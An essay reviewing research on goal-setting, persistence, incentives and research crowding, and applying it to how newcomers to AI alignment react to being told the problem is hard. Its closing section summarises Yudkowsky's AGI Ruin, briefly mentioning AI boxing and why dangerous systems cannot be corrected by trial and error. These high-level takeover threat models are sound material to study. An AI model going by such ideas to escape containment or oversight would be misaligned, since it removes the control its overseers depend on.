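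Introductions to alignment tell newcomers that the problem is hard. Experiments that give people demanding targets or hard tasks are much easier to find than tests of how people respond to being told a problem is hard. But those experiments apply to the introductions only indirectly, through the goals newcomers adopt after hearing the message and how the work feels once they begin.

### What a demanding target does

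Goal-setting theory (Locke and Latham, 1990) holds that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with a vague one such as "do your best", provided they are committed to it. *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004) counts more than 500 studies in support. Goals work partly by raising effort and persistence. They also direct attention towards what they specify and away from everything else, and they can prompt people to look for a better method. *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) describes truck drivers at a timber company who received a demanding goal for daily trips. The drivers began using their radios to coordinate, so that a truck was always waiting when logs were ready to load.

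The drivers already knew how to use a radio, and trips per day were all that mattered. Creative work is different, because a goal can direct attention to something other than creativity. Shalley (1989), in *The effects of goal setting procedures and personal discretion on individuals' creativity*, tested this with an in-basket exercise, in which people propose solutions to problems of the kind that land on an employee's desk. Shalley varied three things:

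- the productivity goal, for how much people produced (difficult, "do your best" or none)
- the creativity goal (difficult, "do your best" or none)
- how much discretion people had over their way of working (high or low).

This gives 18 combinations (3 × 3 × 2). Shalley also reported an experiment with this design in a 1991 journal article. Three judges independently rated the creativity of every solution, and each person's score was the average of those ratings.

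Creativity was lowest when people had a productivity goal but no creativity goal, and when they had neither a creativity goal nor much discretion. People with a difficult productivity goal did well on both productivity and creativity if they also had a creativity goal, whether that creativity goal was difficult or just "do your best". Without a creativity goal, creativity was low even when the productivity goal was only "do your best", so the difficulty of the productivity goal does not seem to have been what lowered creativity.

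Some experiments have also set goals for novelty itself. In one field experiment, students given a specific, difficult novelty goal had more novel and creative ideas than students given only the usual brainstorming rules, but only if they were strongly committed to the goal. The improvement did not come from having more ideas. Keith, in *Tell me what to do not how to do it*, gave 560 undergraduates specific creativity goals, general ones or none, and the specific goals raised creative performance most. Keith also gave some students goals for the process to follow. These goals engaged students more in the creative process but made them feel less autonomous, which reduced their motivation and, in turn, their creativity.

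In *An Experimental Test of the Effects of Goal Types on Creative Performance*, however, Pietsch (2020) found no meaningful difference in creative performance between people given a specific goal, a "do your best" goal or an open goal such as "see how you do". The 247 participants listed unusual uses for an object before and after receiving their goal. The most committed participants had more creative ideas with "do your best" than with a specific goal, which is hard to reconcile with the novelty experiment. In earlier work that Pietsch reviews, some researchers found that specific, challenging goals impeded creative thinking, while Espedido and Searle found that 157 undergraduates were more creative with a very difficult goal than with an easier one.

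These experiments mostly scored how creative the ideas were, and someone can raise that score without thinking of more kinds of idea. Still, the results make it unlikely that aiming high is harmful in itself. Shalley's and Keith's results suggest that the message about alignment may help if it leads a newcomer to think "I must find something nobody has tried". A newcomer who instead thinks "I must publish something useful by summer" has a productivity goal and no creativity goal, the combination that went with low creativity.

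### Difficult goals when nobody has taught you the method

Difficult goals help most when people know what to do and only need to do more of it. On a complex task they have not yet learned, a demanding target can make them perform worse. Seijts and colleagues describe an air traffic control simulation in which Kanfer and Ackerman found that beginners with a specific, high target did worse than beginners who simply did their best. Their explanation was that beginners need most of their attention to work out how the task functions. A target takes some of that attention because people keep checking how far they are from it. According to Seijts and Latham, a target also makes some people so anxious to score well that they jump from one tactic to another and learn little from any of them.

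Whether a goal helps or hurts can depend on when people receive it. Curran (2008), in *Exploration and Exploitation*, notes that in the same simulation a specific, difficult goal hurt performance when people had it from the start but improved performance when they received it from the fifth trial on. The task was no simpler by then, so its complexity cannot explain the change. Curran argues that specific goals make people exploit the best method they know rather than look for others, which helps once they have found a good method but hurts before then. This would also explain why goals sometimes hurt performance on very simple tasks. In one experiment Curran cites, giving people a goal made a simple maze almost impossible to solve. Curran's own experiment, for a master's thesis, broadly supported this explanation.

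One remedy is to replace a performance goal, which specifies a result, with a learning goal, which specifies something to find out. In *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, Winters and Latham (1996) gave 114 business students either a simple or a complex scheduling task. On the simple task, students with a performance goal produced more correct schedules than those told to "do your best". On the complex task, Seijts and colleagues report, students told to "do your best" did better than those with a performance goal, and students with a learning goal, to discover a certain number of strategies, did better than both.

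Seijts and colleagues then had 170 business students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, starting with 7% of the market. In each round, the students could make decisions in ten areas, such as pricing, advertising, research and alliances. After round eight, the simulated industry was deregulated, and the strategies that had worked until then became less effective. One group had a performance goal of reaching a 21% market share. Another had a learning goal of identifying and implementing at least six strategies for increasing market share. A third group just did their best.

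Students with the learning goal ended up with almost twice the market share of those with the performance goal, who did no better than the "do your best" group. The learning-goal students searched for more information and became more confident that they could master the task, and both helped explain their higher market share.

Both goals were specific and demanding, so the experiment is not evidence that easy goals work better than hard ones. Nobody could meet the learning goal by repeating one strategy, so it effectively required variety. Many introductions to alignment give newcomers something closer to the performance goal, because they describe the result that matters, humanity's survival, to people who don't yet know the methods. A course could add a learning goal by asking each student to find, say, six kinds of approach that don't depend on trial and error, and to explain what would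 have to be true for each to work.

The comparison with alignment has limits. The students saw their market share after every round, whereas someone working on the control of future systems may wait years to learn whether an idea was good. The simulation's designers had also built good strategies into it. Latham, who cofounded goal-setting theory, was also an author of the scheduling and mobile phone experiments, so tests by researchers with less of a stake in the theory would be useful.

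### When the work itself feels hard

People notice that creative work is difficult when the obvious ideas run out, even if no one tells them. They then tend to conclude that few ideas are left, which is usually wrong. In *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, Lucas and Nordgren (2015) asked 24 students to spend ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. The students listed about 22 ideas each and predicted that they would think of 9.8 more in another ten minutes. They thought of 15.0, and these later ideas were slightly more original than the earlier ones.

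Lucas and Nordgren repeated the comparison with different tasks and participants. They usually gave participants four minutes, asked for a prediction, and then gave them four more minutes.

| Task | Predicted for the second period | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving food and drink | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Uses for a cardboard box | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Advertising slogans | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Finding a word that links three others | 6.3 | 8.7 |
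| Endings for a comedy sketch, by comedians | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Arithmetic story problems (in the same study as the linking words) | 5.4 | 5.1 |

People judged their future performance fairly well on arithmetic, where they can tell how close they are to an answer. In creative work most attempts fail, and people have little sense of progress until an idea arrives. The 45 comedians had seven years' experience on average and still underestimated themselves, though by less than the students did. The more experienced comedians were no more accurate than the rest.

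How hard the work felt helped explain the mistake. In the linking-word task, people who found the first four minutes harder underestimated their later output by more. They did go on to produce somewhat less (a correlation of −0.24), but they gave difficulty too much weight, as it was much more strongly correlated with lower predictions (−0.54).

The same feeling also predicted who stopped. In the last study, people listed ways for a cancer charity to raise money and earned two cents per idea. After four minutes, they could pay either one cent or six cents, depending on their group, to continue for another four. Those who had found the work harder were less likely to pay, even after Lucas and Nordgren controlled for how many ideas each person had already listed. Those who declined had earned 17 cents on average, for between eight and nine ideas. If their output had then dropped by the same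 proportion as in the cardboard box task, they would have had about five more ideas, worth ten cents, so most of them probably turned down a profit.

A newcomer to alignment who spends an afternoon on the problem, lists four approaches from the syllabus and then gets stuck may decide that there are no others and stop, even though less obvious ideas tend to come later. Having been told that the problem is extremely hard could make stopping more likely, because getting stuck seems to confirm the warning. It could also help, because someone who expected to get stuck has less reason to treat it as a sign to stop. Lucas and Nordgren's experiments don't show which effect is larger, because they measured how hard people found the task but did not vary what people heard about it beforehand, and no task lasted longer than 20 minutes.

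### Being told that a solution is unlikely

In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) varied what they told people about a problem's chance of having a solution. Participants worked on water jar problems, which involve measuring out a given amount of water using jars of fixed sizes. Payne and Duggan told them the true chance and measured how long they worked on problems that had no solution. Across three experiments, people kept trying for longer when they had heard that a solution was more likely. They also kept trying for longer when the problem had more possible states to explore.

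A newcomer who reads that nobody may be able to solve alignment in time has, in effect, been told that the problem is unlikely to be solvable. If they respond as Payne and Duggan's participants did, they will give up sooner. But introductions to alignment also describe the problem as large and mostly unexplored, and people in the experiments searched longer when the space was larger. Stressing how little of the problem anyone has explored may therefore encourage persistence, even alongside a warning that success is unlikely.

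A pessimistic message can widen or narrow a researcher's range of ideas, depending on whether they lose faith in one approach or in the whole problem. Payne and Duggan's participants had only one problem to work on, so giving up meant stopping, but an alignment researcher can drop one approach and take up another. Suppose a researcher has twelve weeks and normally spends six on an approach before abandoning it. If the message cuts that to three, they will try four approaches instead of two, although they will explore each less deeply and may miss the original ideas that persistence would have brought. If the message makes them leave the field after three weeks, they will have tried only one.

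It can also be unclear whose chance of success is low. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) use "initial judgment of solvability" for a person's first impression of how likely a problem is to be solvable, either by themselves or by anyone. Someone who thinks nobody can solve alignment has a reason to work on something else, while someone who thinks only other people might solve it has a reason to defer to them and join an agenda they have already approved. Many people could then stay in the field but crowd into a few kinds of work.

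### Why the effect on effort can go either way

According to goal-setting theory, harder goals improve performance only while people are able to reach them and stay committed to them. When a goal is too hard, people may give up on it, or keep it in name while pursuing something easier. Newcomers to alignment might likewise avoid its central problems. Seijts and Latham warn that ambitious goals without guidance on how to reach them often lead to stress and burnout, and sometimes to dishonesty. They describe a former employee's complaint alleging that unreachable targets had led the telecoms company Lucent to mislead the public.

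A common way to model this in psychology is expectancy times value. How motivated people are to attempt something depends on how likely they think they are to succeed and on how much success is worth to them:

M = p × V

Here M is motivation, p is the perceived chance of success and V is the value of success. If either p or V is zero, the person has no reason to try. A message that alignment is both extremely hard and extremely important lowers p and raises V, so its effect on M depends on which changes more. Suppose a newcomer initially sees a 6% chance of making a useful contribution and values it at 100, and the message triples that value.

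| What the newcomer believes | Chance p | Value V | Motivation M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 6% | 100 | 6 |
| After it, if the chance halves | 3% | 300 | 9 |
| After it, if the chance falls to a third | 2% | 300 | 6 |
| After it, if the chance falls to a sixth | 1% | 300 | 3 |

The probability that matters to a newcomer is the chance that their own work will make a difference, which differs from the chance that humanity survives. MIRI's estimate of a more than 90% chance of extinction does not show how much one more researcher could lower that chance.

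The model can also show how a message about difficulty might change which projects people consider. Suppose a newcomer thinks five projects have chances of success of 20%, 10%, 6%, 4% and 1%. If the message halves all of these, the projects' order stays the same. But many people won't consider a project that seems too unlikely to work. If this newcomer ignores anything below 5%, three projects qualify before the message and only two do afterwards, though they have learned nothing about any particular project. If they instead require p × V to be at least 5, and the message also raises V from 100 to 300, three projects qualify before it and four do afterwards. The same message can therefore make people more cautious or more willing to take on long shots, depending on which rule they use.

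People do not literally multiply these numbers, and the model leaves out habit, curiosity and pride. But Payne and Duggan found that people decide when to give up partly by judging their chance of success and how much effort a solution would take, which fits the part of the model that concerns p. They did not test whether people would persist longer for a more valuable solution.

### What people take difficulty to mean

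A person who struggles with a problem can blame the problem or themselves. *Improving working memory efficiency by reframing metacognitive interpretation of task difficulty* (Autin and Croizet, 2012) reports three randomised experiments, with 310 sixth graders, that tried to influence this choice. Some of the children had a ten-minute session that presented difficulty as a sign of learning rather than of their limits. Those children then did better on tests of working memory (the capacity to hold and manage information while using it) and reading comprehension, and thoughts of incompetence came to mind less readily.

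The result resembles the small benefit of telling people that a racing heart can help them perform. But the tests had right answers, and remembering more words doesn't necessarily make a child more inventive. Better working memory could help someone persist with a line of thought, which is one route to original ideas in the dual pathway model.

Kaspi-Baruch (2018), in *Difference Between Motivational Goal Framing Effects on Creative and Perceptual Task Performance*, asked working adults who were studying business to list uses for a box and a newspaper, and to say what two abstract shapes might represent. Some first read that the task would develop their skills, that they would improve with effort, and that learning mattered more than the result. Others read that it measured a fixed mental ability and that their results would be compared with other people's. Scores rose with both the number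 of ideas and their rarity. The learning group averaged 32.4 points and the ability group 17.0, a large difference (d = 1.00).

The result is weaker than it looks. A control group given ordinary instructions scored 25, not significantly different from either of the other groups, so it isn't clear whether one set of instructions helped, the other hurt, or both. Those two groups had only about 35 people each, and Kaspi-Baruch had excluded participants who could not correctly say what the experiment was measuring, which can unbalance randomly assigned groups. If the effect is real, it may not depend on fear, because anxiety did not differ between the groups. However, the study measured anxiety with a single question, which is a crude method.

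Two newcomers could agree on how hard alignment is and still draw different conclusions. One might think that progress takes a rare kind of mind and that their first proposal will show whether they have it, while the other thinks that everyone gets stuck on this problem and that getting stuck is part of learning it. An experimenter could test whether this difference affects the range of their ideas by telling two groups that alignment is extremely hard, giving each group one of these explanations, and counting the kinds of approach they propose. A third group, told only about the difficulty, would show which explanation had made the difference.

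## High stakes and short deadlines, in experiments and in real emergencies

High stakes and a short deadline have different effects on how widely it makes sense to search for ideas, as a small calculation shows.

### When trying something new pays

Suppose a researcher has a method that yields 1 unit of progress a month. They could instead spend a month testing a new method, making no progress that month. The new method has a 20% chance of working, in which case it yields 3 units in every remaining month. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the old one. Economists describe this as a choice between exploiting what you know and exploring alternatives.

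With T months left, the old method yields T units. If the researcher explores, they can expect an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units a month for the T − 1 months after the test. Exploring therefore pays when

1.4(T − 1) > T

which means when more than 3.5 months remain. With three months left, the researcher can expect 3 units from the old method and 2.8 from exploring. With a year left, the figures are 12 and 15.4.

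Now suppose every unit is worth a million times as much. Both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor, so the threshold is still 3.5 months. Someone who is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, would therefore narrow their search because of a short deadline but not because of high stakes.

The threshold also depends on how good the old method is.

| Monthly yield of the old method | Exploring pays if more than this many months remain |
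|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 11 |

MIRI's warning about the deadline therefore gives readers a reason to stay with familiar methods. But if its warning about today's methods also convinces them that those methods are useless, they should try something else even with two months left.

Nobody knows the real deadline, but in this example it would be a mistake to plan only for the shortest plausible one. If the deadline is equally likely to be 2 or 20 months away, the average is 11 months. The old method then yields 11 units on average and exploring yields 14, but a researcher who planned only for the two-month case would never explore.

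### How high stakes could narrow the search anyway

Most people are not risk-neutral. With four months left, exploring yields 4.2 units on average but has an 80% chance of yielding only 3, while the old method yields a certain 4. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer the 4. If a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the payoff, for example, they should explore only when more than about 5.1 months remain.

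However, multiplying every payoff by a million doesn't change this person's choice either, because with logarithmic utility the choice depends only on the ratios between payoffs. Risk aversion narrows the search, but higher stakes narrow it further only if people become more cautious as the stakes grow. That is plausible, but it is a psychological claim that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

Blame has a more direct effect on whether researchers explore. Suppose a researcher with twelve months left will lose their job unless they produce 12 units. The old method produces exactly 12, while exploring carries an 80% chance of producing 11 and losing the job. If they need 20 units instead, the old method is certain to fail, and exploring is their only chance because it yields 33 units when it succeeds.

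A newcomer to alignment may face both requirements at once. If MIRI is right, humanity needs the 20 units, so the world is better off if newcomers explore. But a newcomer may need only the 12 to get their next grant or job, and a reviewer is unlikely to question the choice of a standard project, even if it fails.

High stakes could also make people worse at thinking, whatever they choose to work on.

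### Large rewards and poor performance

*Large stakes and big mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) tested whether very large rewards make people perform worse. The researchers ran their main experiment in rural India, where a modest research budget could fund rewards that were unusually large for the participants. According to a 2005 working-paper version, 87 residents of a town each played six games that called on motor skills, concentration or creativity. Each person was randomly assigned a maximum reward of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Average spending in rural India was about 495 rupees a month, so someone in the top group who did very well in every game would have earned almost five months' spending.

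In the creativity game, players had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a wooden frame. Eight went in easily, but all nine fit only in a particular arrangement.

| Top reward per game | Games in which players reached the highest level | Solved the puzzle within 2 minutes | Solved it within 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 25.6% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| 40 rupees | 22.2% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| 400 rupees | 6.3% | 0% | 10.3% |

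Raising the reward from 4 to 40 rupees made no significant difference overall, but raising it to 400 lowered performance a lot. Each group had only about 29 people, so the percentages for a single game are rough. The puzzle had one right answer and players got one attempt, so the experiment shows that fewer people found the solution, but not whether they tried fewer kinds of arrangement.

In a second experiment, 24 MIT students added numbers and alternated between two keyboard keys, first for up to $30 and then for up to $300, or in the reverse order. The larger reward made them faster at pressing keys but worse at adding. Ariely and colleagues conclude that high rewards improve performance on tasks that need only effort but can hurt it on tasks that require thought. They suggest several reasons, including that strong motivation narrows attention and that a large sum of money is distracting.

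Being watched had a similar effect, even though the money stayed the same. At the University of Chicago, 39 people tried to solve anagrams in sets of three, sometimes in private and sometimes standing in front of the group. They averaged 1.16 correct answers per set in private and 0.67 in public.

In all these experiments, the outcome depended on what one person did in the next few minutes. The stakes in alignment are enormous, but the outcome hardly depends on what any one newcomer writes in an afternoon, so someone who understands this might feel little performance pressure. A fellowship interview, with a panel watching and a year's income at risk, resembles Ariely and colleagues' experiments much more than reading about extinction does.

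### Room to fail

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) studied exploration more directly. Its 379 participants each ran a computerised lemonade stand for up to 20 rounds, choosing a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of lemon and sugar in each round. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and mentioned that the manager had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but moving there raised profits only for players who also changed the recipe and the price. Players could therefore fine-tune the inherited strategy or accept some bad rounds while they looked for a better one.

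Ederer and Manso randomly varied how they paid people. Some received a fixed wage, and some received half of their profits from all 20 rounds. Others received half of their profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failures did not reduce their pay. People in two more groups had the same contract, except that their game would end after round ten if they had earned less than 800 francs, the game's currency. Those in one of these two groups would receive 250 francs in compensation if that happened.

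| Payment | Choices outside the business district in the first ten rounds | Players at the best location in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Share of late profits | 82% | about 80% |
| Share of late profits, with threat of early ending | 47% | 45% |
| Share of late profits, with threat and compensation | 59% | 65% |

The last-round figures for the two threatened groups leave out people whose game ended early. The threat of an early end eliminated the benefit of the late-profit contract, and compensation restored part of it. Afterwards, players said the threat had left them no room to explore.

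Players could reach the 800-franc threshold without leaving the business district, and Ederer and Manso note that their prediction depended on this. The threshold works like the researcher's 12-unit requirement. If players could not have reached 800 francs with the old strategy, the same threat might have driven them to explore.

Players searched best when they earned a share of late profits and early failures didn't reduce their pay. Players on a fixed wage had no money at stake, so they also lost nothing by experimenting, but many of them did it carelessly. Only 55% kept careful track of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those who earned a share of late profits.

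The results also support the idea that risk aversion narrows the search. Among players who earned a share of all profits, and among those under the threat of an early end, the more risk-averse explored less and were less likely to end up at the school. Risk aversion made no significant difference among players who earned a share of late profits without that threat. Ederer and Manso caution that another trait that goes with risk aversion might be responsible.

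Deadlines may also make people experiment less. Players whose pay depended on profits varied their choices much less in the last ten rounds, when they had less time to benefit from a discovery. But by then they had also learned more about what worked, so the approaching end may explain only part of the change.

The game rewarded exploring by design, because a better strategy existed and players could find it within an hour. Its results are good evidence about which conditions lead people to search, but they have no bearing on whether searching is wise in a field where a better method may not exist.

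Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same pattern in scientists' careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biomedical researchers for long periods, tolerates early failure and gives them a lot of freedom. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health have shorter review cycles and more closely defined targets. Azoulay and colleagues found that Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on government grants. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe "short-term failure will not be punished".

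The institute does not choose its investigators at random, and statistical matching may miss qualities its selectors saw in them. Its appointments also offer several advantages at once, so tolerance of failure may not fully explain the results. Still, both groups worked on problems that matter greatly to patients, and they differed in how soon they had to show results.

These studies suggest paying more attention to the terms on which newcomers to alignment work than to the tone of what they read. A three-month fellowship that ends in a public presentation, with the next job depending on it, resembles the threat of early termination in Ederer and Manso's experiment. A programme could describe the risk of extinction just as starkly and still promise a second term to people whose first project fails.

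### Salamon's argument about emergencies

Experimenters can fix the reward and the number of rounds, but a newcomer to alignment has to decide how much ordinary curiosity to give up for a problem with no known deadline or solution. Anna Salamon, a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, noticed people putting parts of their lives on hold because of AI. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Salamon makes a four-step argument about how to approach this decision.

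1. People can get more done on a narrow task by using up resources they will need later, such as sleep, savings and friends' goodwill. This can make sense for five hours. Over a year, people usually do better if they sleep.
2. Giving up general abilities to make progress on one problem makes sense only if you know how to solve it. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because they know that money will save the house. Without an accurate "map" of this kind, general abilities are more likely to help than whatever you traded them for.
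3. The most dangerous period for AI could come within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and the available maps of how to make AI safe are poor.
4. People who worry about AI should therefore mostly build lasting, general abilities. They should still run the obvious alignment experiments, but without exhausting themselves, and they should keep their hobbies, friendships and wider interests.

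Salamon puts more weight on the poor maps than on the time-scale. The exploration example supports this, because when the known method is worth very little, it makes sense to look for another even close to the deadline.

Salamon also thinks an emergency can widen what people do. A brush with death sometimes shakes people out of habits and false obligations, and AI risk might do the same. One sign would be people "attempting research that might yield fresh insights instead of research that feels predictable". Salamon would distinguish this from panic by looking at whether people's long-term abilities are growing or shrinking.

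Salamon reports mostly seeing people's interests shrink. Many people said that worrying about AI, or joining the effective altruism movement, had left them unable to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. Even when they set time aside for these, they could no longer get absorbed in them. Around 2008, Salamon had hoped that people who cared about AI would try many kinds of science and engineering while watching for clues about the problem. By 2022, funding had met Salamon's highest hopes from that time, but this hope had been less fully met.

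These are anecdotes, though they come from someone who knows many people in the field. A commenter on the post, Laura B, asked whether people in this crowd, who are often prone to depression, would have neglected themselves no matter what they worked on. Salamon replied that a more detailed picture of the causes would be useful.

Other commenters challenged the advice itself. The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested, with little confidence, that a high rate of burnout might be worth accepting. Shlegeris argued that some people are good enough to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. They might do the most good by trying the longer hours, even if they then burn out and leave permanently, particularly if many more people will join the field later, which would make early work count for more. Salamon agreed that this would be right if a single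 engineering project decided the outcome within a year or two, but thought that no project was in that position and that a confused field needs people who notice when their work has stopped making sense.

A commenter called steven0461 asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more about AI risk than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. The hobby has to help more than the thinking it replaces, not just help a little. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer. Understanding a problem poorly is a good reason to explore, but researchers can explore within alignment, by taking up a neglected agenda, as well as outside it.

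Ben Pace doubted that ordinary life builds general abilities. He thought people spend much of it on immediate pleasure and status, so those who stop treating AI as an emergency might just watch more YouTube. Rob Bensinger thought many readers needed nearly the opposite advice, because they asked too little of themselves.

The objections weaken Salamon's advice more than the premises behind it. If nobody knows how to solve a problem, it makes sense to sacrifice less for a fixed plan, and nothing in the comments refutes that. The trial-like debate between AI systems suggests that knowledge from outside the field sometimes helps, but one example isn't enough to determine how much of the freed time should go to unrelated subjects.

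### Crowding and novelty during COVID-19

In early 2020, researchers all over the world turned to COVID-19. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that pharmaceutical firms crowded into projects they could finish quickly. They attribute this to competition, which could have had the same effect even if no one was afraid.

Suppose a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment drug is worth 6. Once either exists, the other is worth half as much, because fewer people need it. Developing the vaccine first yields 10 + 3 = 13, and developing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11. But the vaccine is harder to develop. Suppose it would take a firm working alone a year on average, compared with half a year for the drug, and that rewards lose value at 10% a year with delay. Bryan and colleagues' model then gives the following expected rewards.

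| Number of firms | Reward per firm if all start with the vaccine | Reward for one firm that switches to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.69 | 10.04 |
| 2 | 6.16 | 5.88 |
| 3 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 1.41 |

With one or two firms, each does best by working on the vaccine. With three or more, a firm can gain by switching to the drug, where it has a better chance of being first. The switch lowers the value of the vaccine that the others are working on, but the firm that switches doesn't bear that loss.

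As in the exploration example, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change a firm's choice if the number of firms stays the same. But bigger payoffs attract more firms, and having more firms changes what each one does. High stakes can therefore distort a whole field's choices even if every participant is calm and risk-neutral. The distortion is especially unfortunate because a planner in charge of many firms would want them on the most valuable project. Even if that project were hard, so many firms would finish it quickly.

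Bryan and colleagues then fitted their model to data on firms that entered COVID-19 research between January and June 2020, before large government subsidies could have shaped most of their choices. They estimate that under a planner who maximised the benefit to society, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines and 17% more on novel compounds. Of the 74% gap, 10.2% remained when they assumed that firms earned the full social value of their inventions. Most of the shortage of vaccine projects therefore arose because firms couldn't earn that full value, and only a small part came from the race to be first. These estimates compare firms' choices with an ideal, so they don't show that research was more varied before the emergency.

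Researchers can also crowd into problems that aren't quick to solve. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows in a theoretical model that competition puts too many resources into the problems with the highest returns, so researchers tackle them too soon. Together, the two models suggest that a field with many new entrants can end up with too many people on the most rewarding problems and too few on slow or unfashionable ones.

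Whether alignment has this problem depends on what its researchers want. A researcher who needs a first-author paper has a reason to race a colleague who is already close to a result, while one who only wants AI to be safe does not. An article from the Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions, mentions both altruism and reputation as possible reasons scientists turned to COVID-19. Stressing the stakes presumably attracts many altruists, but they still have to build a reputation to get their next job.

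Evidence from scientific papers published during the pandemic is more encouraging. *Pandemics are catalysts of scientific novelty* (2020) analyzed 98,981 coronavirus papers, scoring their novelty with a language model trained on 29 million biomedical articles. Novelty rose after the outbreak, and so did the share of first-time collaborations. Papers with more of these new partnerships tended to be more novel. International collaboration fell suddenly. It was associated with lower novelty in normal times, but not during the pandemic.

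This finding concerns how unusual each paper was, so it is compatible with the crowding among firms' projects. Many unusual papers can still be about the same few treatments. The rise in novelty may also reflect who was writing. Few people studied coronaviruses before 2020, and researchers who joined them from other fields brought ideas that were new to the subject, even if no individual had become more inventive. The new partnerships fit that explanation well.

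That is encouraging for a small field such as alignment. A frightening message might make each person slightly less flexible but still increase the variety of the field's ideas, if it attracts people with different training. Variety would not increase if the newcomers all came from the same few degree programmes or quickly learned to think like the people already there.

Wars have also sometimes pushed researchers towards new methods. *Second World War and the Direction of Medical Innovation*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, notes that crises sometimes produce valuable innovation, and cites the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg on how shortages, often due to war, can shape technical change. Unlike a deadline, a shortage takes away the old method. In the exploration example, the old method's yield would fall to zero, so people would have to look for something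 else even when they had little time.

### The cost of changing fields

Many of the scientists who turned to COVID-19 had to leave their own subject. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, which appeared in revised form in *Nature* in 2025, used millions of papers and patents to examine how the impact of new work varies with how far it departs from the researcher's earlier work. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had, and this was also true among those who moved into COVID-19 research.

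*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data and the breadth of the method but argues that the study neglects the benefits of pivoting. It also raises other possible explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. For instance, a paper by an outsider might take longer to find readers. Impact is also an imperfect guide to value in a field that may be wrong about which approaches are promising.

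If the penalty is real, it gives people a sensible reason to be less adventurous when time is short. Suppose a physicist who moves into alignment needs a year to become as productive as before. That year hardly matters if there are twenty left, but if there are only two, it is half the available time, and the physicist may do better with a project that uses physics. This narrows the physicist's own range, but not necessarily the field's. If a physicist, a lawyer and a biologist each stay close to what they know, they will probably propose more kinds of ideas between them than if all three retrain in interpretability. The penalty should matter less to students, who have little earlier work to depart from.

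### How alignment differs from a pandemic

Scientists who turned to COVID-19 could observe the disease, and each month of partial progress saved lives. A drug that helped some patients was useful even if a vaccine came later. Partial progress in alignment may be worth much less. If only a complete solution before a certain date would prevent disaster, researchers are like the person who needs 20 units but whose usual method can produce only 12, and the high stakes favour long shots. If better oversight or monitoring gradually lowers the risk, as much current work assumes, alignment looks more like medicine, and steady progress with known methods is worth more.

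The motives differ too. As of May 2020, 84% of the COVID-19 projects on one tracker had at least some private sponsorship, and the firms in Bryan and colleagues' model seek only profit. Alignment offers fewer patents, though credit and jobs could have a similar effect. The field is also much smaller than pandemic research was, so a few hundred newcomers could shift the balance of its research more easily.

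Slow feedback may be the most important difference, since a clinical trial can show within months whether a drug works. In the exploration example, if the test takes c months instead of one, exploring is worthwhile only when more than 3.5 × c months remain. In December 2026, someone who thinks their work will stop mattering at the end of 2028, when by one estimate AI research will probably be automated, has about 25 months. On these odds, a test is worth running if it takes up to seven months, which leaves room for a good deal of exploration.

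The calculation changes if the test never shows clearly whether the new method works. If a method that doesn't work yields nothing, adopting the new one would give 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units a month on average, less than the old method's 1, however much time remained. The researcher should then stay with the old method, provided they know that it yields 1. But nobody has been able to check the old method's yield for systems more capable than people, either.

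## Being shown why earlier ideas fail

Newcomers to alignment often learn about proposals by reading why those proposals won't work. These critiques contain arguments about particular ideas, so they can give readers good reasons to narrow their search. They can also lead readers to discard ideas that somebody could have fixed.

### What *AGI Ruin* lists

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a prominent catalogue of reasons earlier ideas fail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The essay opens BlueDot's follow-on course, and AI Safety Fundamentals, a series of introductory courses, offers a recording of it.

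The essay has 43 numbered points. In the first nine, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can sidestep the problem. For example, he argues that building only weak, safe systems, as people often suggest, wouldn't stop someone else from building a dangerous one, and that any system powerful enough to stop them would itself be dangerous. The next 27 points are technical, and the last seven are about the field and its researchers.

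Some of the technical points concern a single scheme, such as keeping an AI in a "box" that limits its contact with the world. Others count against whole families of proposals. For example, developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so whatever they train into it under safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky considers this point alone "sufficient to kill a lot of naive proposals".

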